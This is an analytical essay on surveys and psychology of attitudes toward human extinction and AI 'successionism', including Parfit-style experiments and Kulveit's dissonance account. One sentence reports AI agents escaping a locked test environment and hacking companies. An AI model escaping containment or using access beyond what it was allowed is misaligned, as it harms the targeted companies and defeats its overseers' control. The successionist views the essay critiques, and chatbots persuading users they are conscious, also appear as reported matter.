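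These intervals account only for chance in who took part, and assume that everyone meant what they answered. Some people click through online surveys without reading. If nobody thinks extinction would be good, but 6% of respondents choose one of the three answers at random, a third of those will choose "good", and 2% of all respondents will appear to welcome human extinction. Random clicking adds proportionally much less to a common answer like "bad", and may even reduce it, because two-thirds of the careless respondents choose something else.

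Researchers try to remove careless respondents with an attention check, a question that anyone reading it should get right. Coleman and colleagues excluded 13 of 198 people from the first US survey for failing one, and 59 of 202 from the Chinese survey. If the check had four possible answers, someone clicking at random would pass a quarter of the time, so one careless person would get through for every three caught. That would leave about four in the US sample and 20 in the Chinese one. They would account for one or two of the 12 American "good" answers, but six or seven of the 13 Chinese ones. The check may not have had four answers, and people who failed it may not have clicked at random throughout, but the Chinese figure still deserves much less confidence than the American ones.

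People who answer as a joke are a worse problem than careless people, because they will all choose "good" as the most outrageous answer. If 2% of respondents are joking, they inflate that answer as much as 6% clicking at random. Attention checks won't catch them, because they read the questions carefully. Some people who would welcome extinction may be too embarrassed to say so, which would lower the figure, but this effect is probably weaker in an anonymous online survey. The share of Americans on these panels who sincerely think extinction would be good is therefore probably somewhat below 6 or 7%.

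### Why the figures do not show a decline

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 paper by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, 143 of 183 Americans (78%) called human extinction bad, compared with 66% to 70% in the later surveys. This difference alone may not mean that people have become less concerned about extinction.

But the 2019 survey offered only two answers, "bad" and "not bad". Someone who thinks extinction would probably be bad, but is unsure because of what humans have done to other animals, would choose "bad" from those two and might choose "neither good nor bad" if offered it as a third. If one person in ten switched answers this way, the share answering "bad" would fall by ten percentage points without anyone changing their mind.

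The 2024 survey shows a similar effect within a single group of people. Only 66% chose "bad" from the three answers. When the researchers then asked the same people how bad extinction would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, 74% answered above the midpoint. Some people who had not chosen "bad" must therefore have rated extinction as fairly bad. Perhaps the wording "how bad" encouraged them to give a higher rating.

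Both research teams used a seven-point scale, so these results are easier to compare. The average was 5.61 in the 2019 paper and 5.56 in the 2024 survey. These averages show no sign of a decline, but they don't prove that opinion stayed the same, because the scale labels differed slightly and neither sample was representative. To detect a decline, researchers would have to ask similar samples the same question several years apart.

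### Whether people would try to prevent extinction

People can also accept extinction because they think it isn't worth resisting. In the first US survey, 92.4% of respondents thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. The 14 people who disagreed are the closest thing in the survey to fatalists. Coleman and colleagues set a higher bar when they asked 568 other Americans whether society could "meaningfully" reduce the risk this century, and 67% answered above the midpoint of the scale. The remaining third were neutral or doubtful, so the number of people who seem resigned depends heavily on how large a reduction the question asks about.

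On a scale from 1 to 7, people also rated governments' ability to reduce the risk at 5.8, companies' at 4.9, and typical citizens' at 3.0. A person who does nothing about extinction may simply think preventing it is the government's job.

The surveys gave conflicting impressions of how much people want done to reduce the risk of extinction. In the first, 63% agreed that this should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median respondent thought the world should spend 11% of its income on it, and guessed that it spends 2%. But in the 2024 survey, participants had to rank extinction against seven other issues, from 1 (most important) to 8 (least).

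| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing the risk of extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.67 |

Extinction came sixth of the eight issues by average rank, but people disagreed sharply about where to place it. The standard deviation of its ranks, a measure of how widely they were spread, was 2.73. It would have been about 2.3 if everyone had ordered the issues at random. The larger spread means that many people ranked extinction near the top and many others ranked it near the bottom.

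Participants who ranked preventing extinction low didn't necessarily accept extinction. They may have thought that people who are ill or homeless now need help first. They also didn't think extinction was likely enough to be the top priority. The median American in the first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became the top priority. The median Chinese answers were 15% and 40%.

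Coleman and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether they could change these priorities. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first said how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people would have to be to become society's highest priority. They then answered the same question about a risk to the whole human race. The researchers hoped the comparison would make the scale of extinction more vivid, and it lowered the median probability that people required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it made almost no difference when participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction, the average was 0.64 with the comparison and 0.54 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

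In the other experiment, some participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. One exercise concerned an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of people. Most of the trained participants learned the method, and 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. But their priorities were almost the same as the untrained group's (−0.69 against −0.68). The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, which gave them less reason to put extinction first.

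The researchers suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed. The control groups in the two experiments give some reason for doubt. They answered similar questions about resources two months apart, but averaged 0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other. A difference in the wording, the order of the questions or the participants had a much larger effect than either lesson did. A safer conclusion is that a short lesson about high stakes doesn't change people's priorities, even when it changes the numbers they give.

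### Opinions about replacement by AI

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the public, or of AI researchers, whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. A useful survey would have to specify how humanity ends and what replaces it. It would also have to ask separately whether people want that outcome and whether they think anyone could stop it.

Max Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) comes fairly close to measuring these views. It asked visitors to a website who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and which of 12 possible futures they preferred. Conn (2017) summarises these futures in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In one, an AI runs society under strict rules and most people are glad of it. Nearly 15,000 people responded, but they were volunteers, and the survey accompanied Tegmark's book about AI. If people who are fascinated by superintelligence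 were more likely to answer, the large sample does not correct for that bias.

Surveys of AI researchers often collect predictions. In Emerj's small poll, *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?*, 63% of the researchers expected humans to still have a role once machines were far more intelligent, and 33% thought it could go either way. Only one was sure that humans would become irrelevant, and we can't tell from that prediction whether the person would be delighted or horrified by the outcome.

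The best representative evidence is about whether people want anyone to build such machines at all. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs a survey of Americans called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI (AI that can have experiences). According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% also supported a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, 72% supported one on robot-human hybrids, and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. Merging with machines, which some people hope will let us avoid choosing between survival and replacement, is apparently no more popular than creating sentient AI.

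These remain the latest published AIMS figures on bans. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) reports that Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025 but gives no new results for these questions, and the institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* page still offers the 2023 data for download. A newer poll suggests that people are still wary. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that in a national survey of 2,000 American adults, most opposed developing human-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable. Future of Life Institute works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it has an interest in the result. Its question also differs too much from the AIMS questions to show a trend.

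The 37% who did not support banning smarter-than-human AI did not necessarily want it to replace anyone. Most may have been unsure, or hoped that it would cure diseases. People who support a ban may still care about machines. Pauketat says that Americans' moral concern for AI was surprisingly high in 2021 and had risen by 2023, and people can think that a sentient AI would deserve kindness while preferring that nobody makes one. Perhaps the most telling figure is that only 2.5% of respondents in 2023 thought AI development was too slow. That group presumably includes effective accelerationists, along with people who were impatient for quite different reasons and a few who chose the wrong answer by mistake.

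### Opinions in the AI industry

People who build AI may think differently from the public, but the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. In September 2025, Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox and reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI employees were there, along with people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. At drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her it would be okay if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Samuel concluded that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential.

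The researcher's remark is good evidence that at least one person at a major company holds the view. It is much weaker evidence about his colleagues, because Faggella invited people who were interested in the subject. Faggella told one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Opinions in the room still differed. Carson wanted AI to remain a tool, some guests hoped to enhance the human species, and others wanted descendants who were no longer human.

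Attendance at events doesn't help much in estimating how many people hold these views. An earlier Faggella event in San Francisco drew about 100 guests, according to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. If 20,000 people worked on advanced AI, 200 of them would favour replacement at a rate of one in 100, and 2,000 at one in ten. Either group would be large enough to fill an event of that size.

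A month after the New York symposium, the *Wall Street Journal* published David A. Price's essay about the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", his name for people in AI who are untroubled that machines might displace humanity. In the extracts on Slashdot, Price calls this a niche position with influential believers. When he asked how common it was, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, said that AI researchers talk this way at dinners and parties all the time but that few actually believe it. Lanier was more concerned that those few occupy "stations of great influence".

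Lanier's two observations are compatible. People may repeat a shocking idea at dinner because it is fun to argue about, and one enthusiast can start the same argument at many dinners. Lanier is also an outspoken critic of Silicon Valley, so he may remember such conversations better than ordinary ones. His estimate that believers are few is only an impression, but he has spent decades among these people, and a higher estimate would have made a more dramatic story.

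Later accounts can make a small group seem larger. The headline of Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* says that people Price described as untroubled by extinction secretly hope for it, although Sutton, the most eminent of them, had stated his view openly and with conditions. An academic paper, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), states that ideas about AI succeeding humanity have "gradually gained momentum", but cites only Samuel's article for this. Samuel and Price both mention Larry Page's quarrel with Elon Musk, so a reader of both might count it twice. An increase in articles about successionism shows that journalists have become more interested in it, but the number of successionists could have stayed the same.

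There is also evidence on the other side. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the signatory list made that day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The number of signatories later reached 1,324. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

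Many more people signed this statement than went to Faggella's parties, but the comparison is unfair to the successionists. Signing takes a minute, and OpenAI endorsed the effort in a message that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, whereas successionism is so unpopular that Samuel had to promise not to name anyone but the main speakers. Signing also doesn't amount to rejecting replacement. A successionist who wanted to ensure that the successor was conscious and happy would have an excellent reason to want a way to slow AI development. Others may have been thinking of accidents, because only a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The statement does show that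 more than a thousand people in the industry don't regard the pace of AI as uncontrollable, which is evidence against fatalism, at least among those who signed.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in an essay on 30 November 2026 that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence if the only way to build it meant people losing control of what happens to them (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). They also thought every leading AI company should be willing to make the same commitment (Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). Altman has said that he and Brockman strongly disagree with even a gradual handover of control to AI (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

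This clearly rejects both successionism and handover, but it comes from executives whose customers and regulators would be appalled by anything else. Their employees may disagree. Samuel lists Altman among the "tech heavyweights" who have come on board with effective accelerationism, because he once told its founder on social media, "you cannot outaccelerate me". In November he wrote that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more. He may have changed his mind, or the earlier post may have been a joke about speed that had nothing to do with replacing anybody. A tally of the industry's opinions could put him on either side, depending on which post it counted.

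## Counting deaths and overlooking the future

Most people in the surveys called extinction bad, yet they ranked preventing it below improving healthcare and reducing homelessness. This may be because they judge a catastrophe by the deaths they can picture and give little thought to the future that would be lost. Extinction would then seem only a little worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone.

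### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit predicted this reaction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), long before anyone tested it. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences was greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

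His reason was that most of civilisation's history could still lie ahead. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If its possible history were a day, less than a second would have passed. Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the largest possible sum of happiness, most of which would be in the future. Others care little about that sum but a great deal about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in all three would probably come in later centuries.

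Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested the prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% so that readers would find humanity's recovery plausible. For a world of eight billion people, the two steps are as follows.

| Step | Extra deaths | What happens afterwards |
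|---|---|---|
| From no catastrophe to 80% dead | 6.4 billion | Humanity may recover |
| From 80% dead to everyone dead | 1.6 billion | No more people, ever |

Anyone who counts only deaths will find the first step four times as bad. Also counting the people who might have lived later can reverse the answer. The researchers cite Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that at least 10¹⁶ human lives could still lie ahead, which is about 1.6 million for every person killed in the first step.

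The reversal depends on the survivors recovering, however. If the population always stayed at a fifth of what it would have been without the catastrophe, the first step would eliminate four-fifths of all present and future lives and would still be four times as bad as the second over any time span. Someone who expected the survivors to die out anyway would blame the first step for the loss of the whole future. A person can therefore care a great deal about the future and still say that the first step is worse.

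### What changes people's answers

The researchers put the question to 1,251 British people, randomly divided into five groups, and then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and total destruction last then said whether the step from first to second or from second to last was greater. The researchers counted anyone who chose the step to total destruction as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

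One group read the plain version. Another read about zebras, because people presumably feel less for dying zebras than for dying humans and so might pay more attention to the loss of the species. A third read a version in which 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children, but nobody died. A fourth read the plain version and was asked to remember the long-term consequences, including the chance of recovering from anything short of extinction. The last group read that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

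| Version | UK: uniquely bad | US: uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. A third sample, of 196 Oxford students, read only the plain and utopian versions. In the plain version, 37% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 77% in the utopian version. The researchers report 2,507 participants in total, including the 183 Americans in the preliminary survey, but the samples they list add up to 2,485.

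The zebra and sterilisation results suggest that thinking about people dying draws attention away from the future. The sterilisation evidence is weaker than the British figure alone suggests. The American increase was ten percentage points, less than half the British one, and it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The effect probably isn't zero, but its size is uncertain. The zebra result also has another explanation. Conservation campaigns have taught people to think of animals as species that can be lost, and few people have practised thinking about their own species that way.

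A different weakness of the reminder and the utopia is that participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. In a forum comment on *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a writer for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of research, compared the utopian version to leading a witness. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the experiments, also called it a very strong manipulation. Participants given the milder reminder still read that they should think about the long term, and then that extinction would leave humanity without one. The reminder also mentions recovery, so some participants may have changed their answer because they now thought the survivors had better prospects.

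The percentages leave out everybody who ranked the outcomes differently, which was 17% of the British group that read the plain version. Including them lowers the British figures to 19% for the plain version and 67% for the utopian one, so the pattern holds. But the people left out may be the most interesting for studying acceptance of extinction. Someone who thought extinction was the best outcome would have given an unexpected ranking and never reached the main question, as would someone who thought a quick end for everybody was kinder than leaving a fifth of humanity alive after the catastrophe. When an audience member asked about such answers, Schubert said that online surveys always produce some that are hard to understand. That is a reasonable explanation for most of them, but it fits the Oxford students less well, since 34 of the 99 who read the plain version gave an unexpected ranking.

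The researchers also tested 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media groups. Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. In this sample, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 95% in the utopian one. The researchers suggest that this judgement may motivate people to work on the problem. People could also have learned it after entering the field, since many people there know Parfit's comparison.

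### Expecting a poor future

People who expect little from the future have less reason to mind losing it. In the preliminary survey, Americans rated how good the future would be if humanity survived, and those who expected a better one judged extinction to be worse. The correlation was 0.51, so expectations of the future statistically account for about 26% (0.51 squared) of the variation in how bad people judged extinction to be. General optimism had a correlation of 0.32 with judging extinction bad and accounts for about 10%.

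Schubert suggested in his talk that pessimism may be a key reason why people think extinction relatively unimportant. He found this encouraging because a gloomy forecast should be easier to correct than a deep moral conviction. He told the audience that people expected a future slightly worse than the present, but the average in the published survey was 4.48 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant about as good as now, so respondents were not very pessimistic on average. Someone who expects later generations to live about as well as we do has no obvious reason to be indifferent to their never existing, unless he also thinks that present lives are barely worth living.

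The correlations don't show that pessimism lowers concern. Someone who dislikes people might expect them to handle the future badly and also not much mind their extinction, while someone in a bad mood might have given low ratings to everything. The experiments provide better evidence because the researchers randomly chose who read about a utopia. Promising a wonderful future raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 26 percentage points in Britain and 27 in America, compared with the reminder alone. Expectations therefore probably matter, at least when they are extravagantly good. No group read about a bleak future, so the experiments don't directly test whether pessimism makes people care less.

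*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, describes another way a dark outlook could discourage people from protecting the future. In its model, the risk of extinction makes people impatient, because it is better to consume now than to save for a time that may never come. Ordinary mortality has a weaker effect, since parents can leave things to their children, but extinction would take the children too. If the chance of extinction is 1% every year, there is only about a 37% chance that anyone will be alive in a century to benefit from what we do today. At 0.1%, the chance is about 90%. Much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe comes later, so people who think humanity is probably doomed anyway have less incentive to pay for prevention. This is only a theory about how rational people would behave, but it implies that someone might neglect the future even after thinking carefully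 about it.

### Numbness to large numbers

Feelings about deaths don't grow in proportion to their number. In the British Academy Review (2010), the psychologist Christopher Olivola points out that a rise in a death toll from 10 to 20 seems huge, but a rise from 1,000 to 1,010 seems trivial, although ten more people have died in both cases. He and his co-author Namika Sagara think we judge a death toll by where it ranks among the ones we remember. We hear about many small disasters and few enormous ones, so ten extra deaths move a small disaster past many others in that ranking but move a large one past hardly any. As they predicted, sensitivity to additional deaths faded more as tolls rose in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common.

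If Olivola is right, people would see little difference between 6.4 billion deaths and 8 billion, because both exceed the death toll of any event they remember.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for many years about the dangers of AI, collects more evidence of this insensitivity to scale in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). In one study, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, while other groups would pay $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another, making a risk from drinking water 600 times greater only quadrupled what people would pay to remove it. Yudkowsky also cites evidence that feelings about deaths follow a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount of feeling. On that scale, 6.4 billion deaths would cause 99% as much distress as 8 billion, though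 the number of deaths is only 80% as large. Numbness and careful counting both favour the first of Parfit's steps, so we can't tell from people's answers to his question which of the two led to them.

Some of the experiments on numbness have not replicated well. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people thought saving a fixed number of lives was more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. FORRT's replication register lists the later evidence as mixed, because three attempts to repeat the paper's first study found the opposite.

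Research on charity has a similar history. According to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold after newspapers showed the body of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old boy who drowned in 2015. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May attracted far less attention. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, found that compassion may begin to fade with the second victim. Swedish students said they would give an average of 37.7 crowns to one hungry child but only 26.3 to two. When other students had real money to give away, the gap was smaller (24.5 crowns against 21.5) and would not be statistically significant on a stricter, two-sided test. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals for one victim and appeals for many. Butts, Lunt and colleagues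 (2019) reviewed the literature in *Helping one or helping many?* and reported that studies often demonstrate the effect but explain it differently.

Even a robust effect would only partly explain calmness about extinction, because the victims in these studies are strangers (or birds), whereas extinction would kill the participants themselves, their children and everyone they have ever met. Yudkowsky thinks people fail to make this connection. He observes that they discuss the end of humanity calmly, though they would be outraged by a proposal to destroy Paris and horrified to hear that their own child had cancer. Some who would never hurt a child tell him that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive. He thinks people react to the description of an event and forget what the event would include, and that they associate the word "extinction" with novels, prophecies and philosophy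 books.

Yudkowsky calls this only an anecdotal observation, and he noted in 2008 that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks. Schubert and his colleagues have since run experiments on the subject, but they did not test this idea. A researcher could test it by asking one group how bad human extinction would be, and asking a second group the same question after having them name ten people they love, all of whom would die in it. If Yudkowsky is right, the second group should be much less calm.

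### Whether it is a mistake to focus on the living

Choosing the first step may not be a mistake. On the person-affecting view, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the loss of future generations adds nothing to the harm of the last 1.6 billion deaths. The first step is then four times as bad because it kills four times as many people. Many people may lean towards this view. When the researchers asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Those who thought it does get better were slightly more likely to find extinction bad (r = 0.22).

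Parfit could not easily have dismissed such people as confused. He wanted a theory of our duties to future people that would solve the non-identity problem without absurd consequences elsewhere. He called it Theory X and admitted he had failed to find it.

The effect of the reminder, however, suggests that some people had overlooked future generations. It gave them almost no information they couldn't have worked out themselves, yet the British share who found extinction uniquely bad more than doubled. Someone who had already considered future generations and decided that they don't count would have had no reason to answer differently. Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Perhaps reflection leads people towards Parfit's view, although people who enjoy puzzles may simply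 be more willing to answer an abstract question as it is posed.

We can estimate roughly how many people had overlooked the future if we assume that the prompts moved people only towards finding extinction uniquely bad. The British participants then fall into four groups. About 23% find extinction uniquely bad unprompted, 27% do only when reminded of the long term, 26% do only if the future would be wonderful, and 23% never do. Only the 27% clearly overlooked the future, and fewer did if some of them were trying to please the researchers. The 26% may have considered an ordinary future and judged it to be worth less than 6.4 billion lives. The 23% who never find extinction uniquely bad may hold the person-affecting view.

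Yudkowsky himself warns against using psychology to win arguments. He advises anyone who suspects an opponent of bias to find the factual errors first, and asks why the psychology would matter if there were none. Someone who puts the living first has made no factual error.

### Indifference and endorsement

People who neglected the future would be most indifferent to a painless extinction, because they would look only for victims and find none. They would still want to prevent a violent extinction, since it would kill eight billion people, though they might rank it no higher than other enormous disasters. Most people evidently don't overlook the future altogether, since the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed considered even a painless extinction bad on average.

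Overlooking the future doesn't explain why some people would welcome extinction or replacement. Shiller's case for replacing humanity depends on how well future generations could live, and Faggella's on kinds of bliss that may not exist for centuries. Both would probably agree with Parfit that most of what matters lies in the future, and disagree with him only about who should exist then. Benatar has also considered the people who might be born in the distant future, and he believes it would be better for them never to be born. Shiller, Faggella and Benatar all reached their conclusions by considering the long-term consequences, so reminding them to do so probably wouldn't change their minds.

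## How discomfort and a sense of inevitability change what people accept

An engineer may believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity and still work every day to make it more capable. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a conflict cognitive dissonance. He could end it by resigning, but it may be easier to change a belief, for instance by deciding that a world without humans would be no great loss. Someone with no part in building AI might come to the same belief because she is certain that she cannot stop machines from taking over, and would rather look forward to this than dread it. Both people would be rationalising, which means adopting a belief because it removes discomfort and finding the reasons afterwards.

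### Kulveit's account of successionism

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea of dissonance to successionism in his October 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He thinks successionists are wrong and their views dangerous, but for most of the essay he sets this aside and asks why the views might spread. Ideas can spread because they are useful, because believers feel obliged to pass them on, or because they relieve a tension that many people feel. Kulveit thinks AI produces a great deal of tension.

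He describes five sources of this discomfort. First, most people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, yet almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Second, progress in AI is sad even if nobody dies, because people's skills and achievements will matter less once machines surpass them. Third, a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is so dreadful to think about that people have an incentive to play it down or see it more favorably. Fourth, people like to be on the winning side of history, and AI looks likely to win. Fifth, a few centuries of experience have taught people that technology makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with a warning that AI might end it.

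To be relieved of all this, an AI developer would need to believe that his work makes him a hero, that he is on the right side of history, and that the future will be good. Successionism is a story that lets him believe all three. If AIs will be wiser and happier than humans, then by building them he is helping to create something better, and he need not grieve over what it replaces.

Kulveit mentions several other comforting beliefs that he considers more common: that careful people should build AI before careless ones do, that one has to work close to the technology to make it safe, and that the risk isn't so high. An engineer who believes any of these can go to work with a clear conscience and still want humanity to survive. Dissonance might therefore explain why an engineer adopts some comforting belief, but not why a few people go as far as accepting human extinction or replacement.

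Kulveit argues that people seldom invent ideologies from nothing. They recombine ideas already in circulation and repeat the combinations that ease the tension. He finds many ideas that could serve this purpose. Misanthropes dwell on human cruelty and stupidity, and some environmentalists on collective guilt for harm to animals and the planet, so it can seem only fair for something better to take over. Campaigners against racism and cruelty to animals have persuaded many people to widen their moral circle, the set of beings whose interests they think count. Successionists can appeal to the same feeling and describe loyalty to humans as another prejudice. Claims that AIs are conscious or are our children also raise the machines' standing.

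Successionists also borrow the idea that history has a direction nobody can change, which Kulveit says communists and fascists used before them. One effective accelerationist text he quotes puts this in scientific terms, claiming that thermodynamics makes the universe favour whatever captures more energy. His last ingredient is the admiration for speed, struggle and strength found in Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists. His example is the investor Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* paraphrases a Futurist manifesto. Andreessen isn't a very good example, because he insists in the same passage that humans will always be the masters of technology, and successionists hope for the reverse.

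Kulveit thinks AI systems may now help spread these ideas. A chatbot persona that convinces users it is conscious may make them protective of it, and protective users will pass its ideas on to others. AI companies have the opposite incentive, and often instruct their assistants to deny being conscious and to seem content serving people. He expects chatbots to spread mostly mild versions of these ideas, with talk of partnership and cosmic evolution, but admits the overall effect is unclear.

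### Objections to the account

Kulveit offers no data. His quotations from people such as Faggella, Moravec and Sutton show that successionists use the older ideas, but they can't show that discomfort led anyone to adopt those ideas.

One reader of the essay objected that Kulveit gives too much weight to the relief of tension. The reader thought that most people who hold successionist beliefs reached them largely by thinking about value, consciousness and the long-term future, and that relief was at most a secondary cause. The reader added that one could explain the fear of AI the same way. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people enjoy feeling that they have a secret and enormously important insight. This may be true of a few people who worry about AI, but it explains the rest poorly. Another commenter complained that "this idea I disagree with is spreading because it's convenient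 for my enemies" is a very old argument, and that scientific vocabulary makes it sound authoritative without anyone running an experiment.

Kulveit replied that he does not think most ideas spread by relieving dissonance. He finds the spread of successionism puzzling because the idea doesn't help people predict events, control the physical world or cooperate, and he doubts that good arguments explain it either. He says that ethics and forecasting are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses. The philosophers Shiller and Dietrich are possible exceptions.

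The reply gives a reason to look for an explanation other than the quality of the arguments, but it doesn't show that the explanation is dissonance. People may repeat successionist ideas because they find them exciting, or because someone they admire holds them.

The account has a testable consequence. Kulveit writes that the tension grows as artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) comes nearer, and that it is strongest among people socially close to those developing it. If the tension produces successionism, successionists should become more common every year and be most common in and around the AI companies. Nobody has published figures that could confirm either pattern.

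Even if successionists did turn out to be unusually common in AI companies, a simpler explanation would be that people who already like the idea of digital minds apply for jobs building them. Moravec wrote *Mind Children* in 1988, when by his own estimate the machines that would replace us were up to a century away, so he can hardly have been trying to calm his fears of an imminent catastrophe. Kulveit could answer that he is explaining why the idea spreads now, not why Moravec thought of it.

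A survey could distinguish between the two explanations by asking new employees at AI companies about replacement in their first week and again two years later. If dissonance changes minds, the employees who first thought AI was dangerous should move furthest towards successionism, because only they have a conflict to resolve. If the industry merely attracts successionists, they would already hold that view when they arrive, and the others would have no particular reason to adopt it.

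### How well dissonance theory has held up

The psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Researchers have tested it most often by having students write arguments for something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The researcher instructs some students to write and reminds others that they are free to refuse. Students who agreed freely can't excuse what they wrote by saying they were following instructions, so they should feel more dissonance and relieve it by deciding that higher fees wouldn't be so bad.

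In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran a version with ten students in each group. Students who argued for banning alcohol on campus, though free to refuse, moved towards the ban by 2.4 standard deviations more than the comparison group, a very large effect. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment with some improvements in 39 laboratories across 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). They recruited 4,898 participants and kept 3,822 for the main analysis, excluding, among others, those who had guessed what the study was about. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies the university might look into.

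| | Against own view, free to refuse | Against own view, instructed | Neutral topic, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier session | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their opinions. The gap between the first two groups was 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and could easily be due to chance. Arguing against their own view made students slightly more supportive of the policy than the neutral group (by 0.26 standard deviations), whether or not they felt free to refuse. On average, they still firmly opposed it.

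The results about discomfort count more strongly against an explanation like Kulveit's. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than the others, as Festinger would have expected. If they had changed their minds to escape this feeling, the discomfort should help explain the change, but it did not. Among students who freely argued for the policy, those who reported the most discomfort supported it least afterwards, perhaps because they had opposed it most strongly to begin with. The students who moved towards the policy may instead have persuaded themselves, since anyone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find one or two of them convincing.

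Self-persuasion could happen in the AI industry too. A founder who tells investors, recruits and journalists every week that superintelligence will be wonderful keeps having to find reasons, and he may come to believe them without ever having felt uneasy. If Kulveit's account is right, the people who feel most uneasy should change their minds most, whereas self-persuasion should have the most effect on those who argue the case most often.

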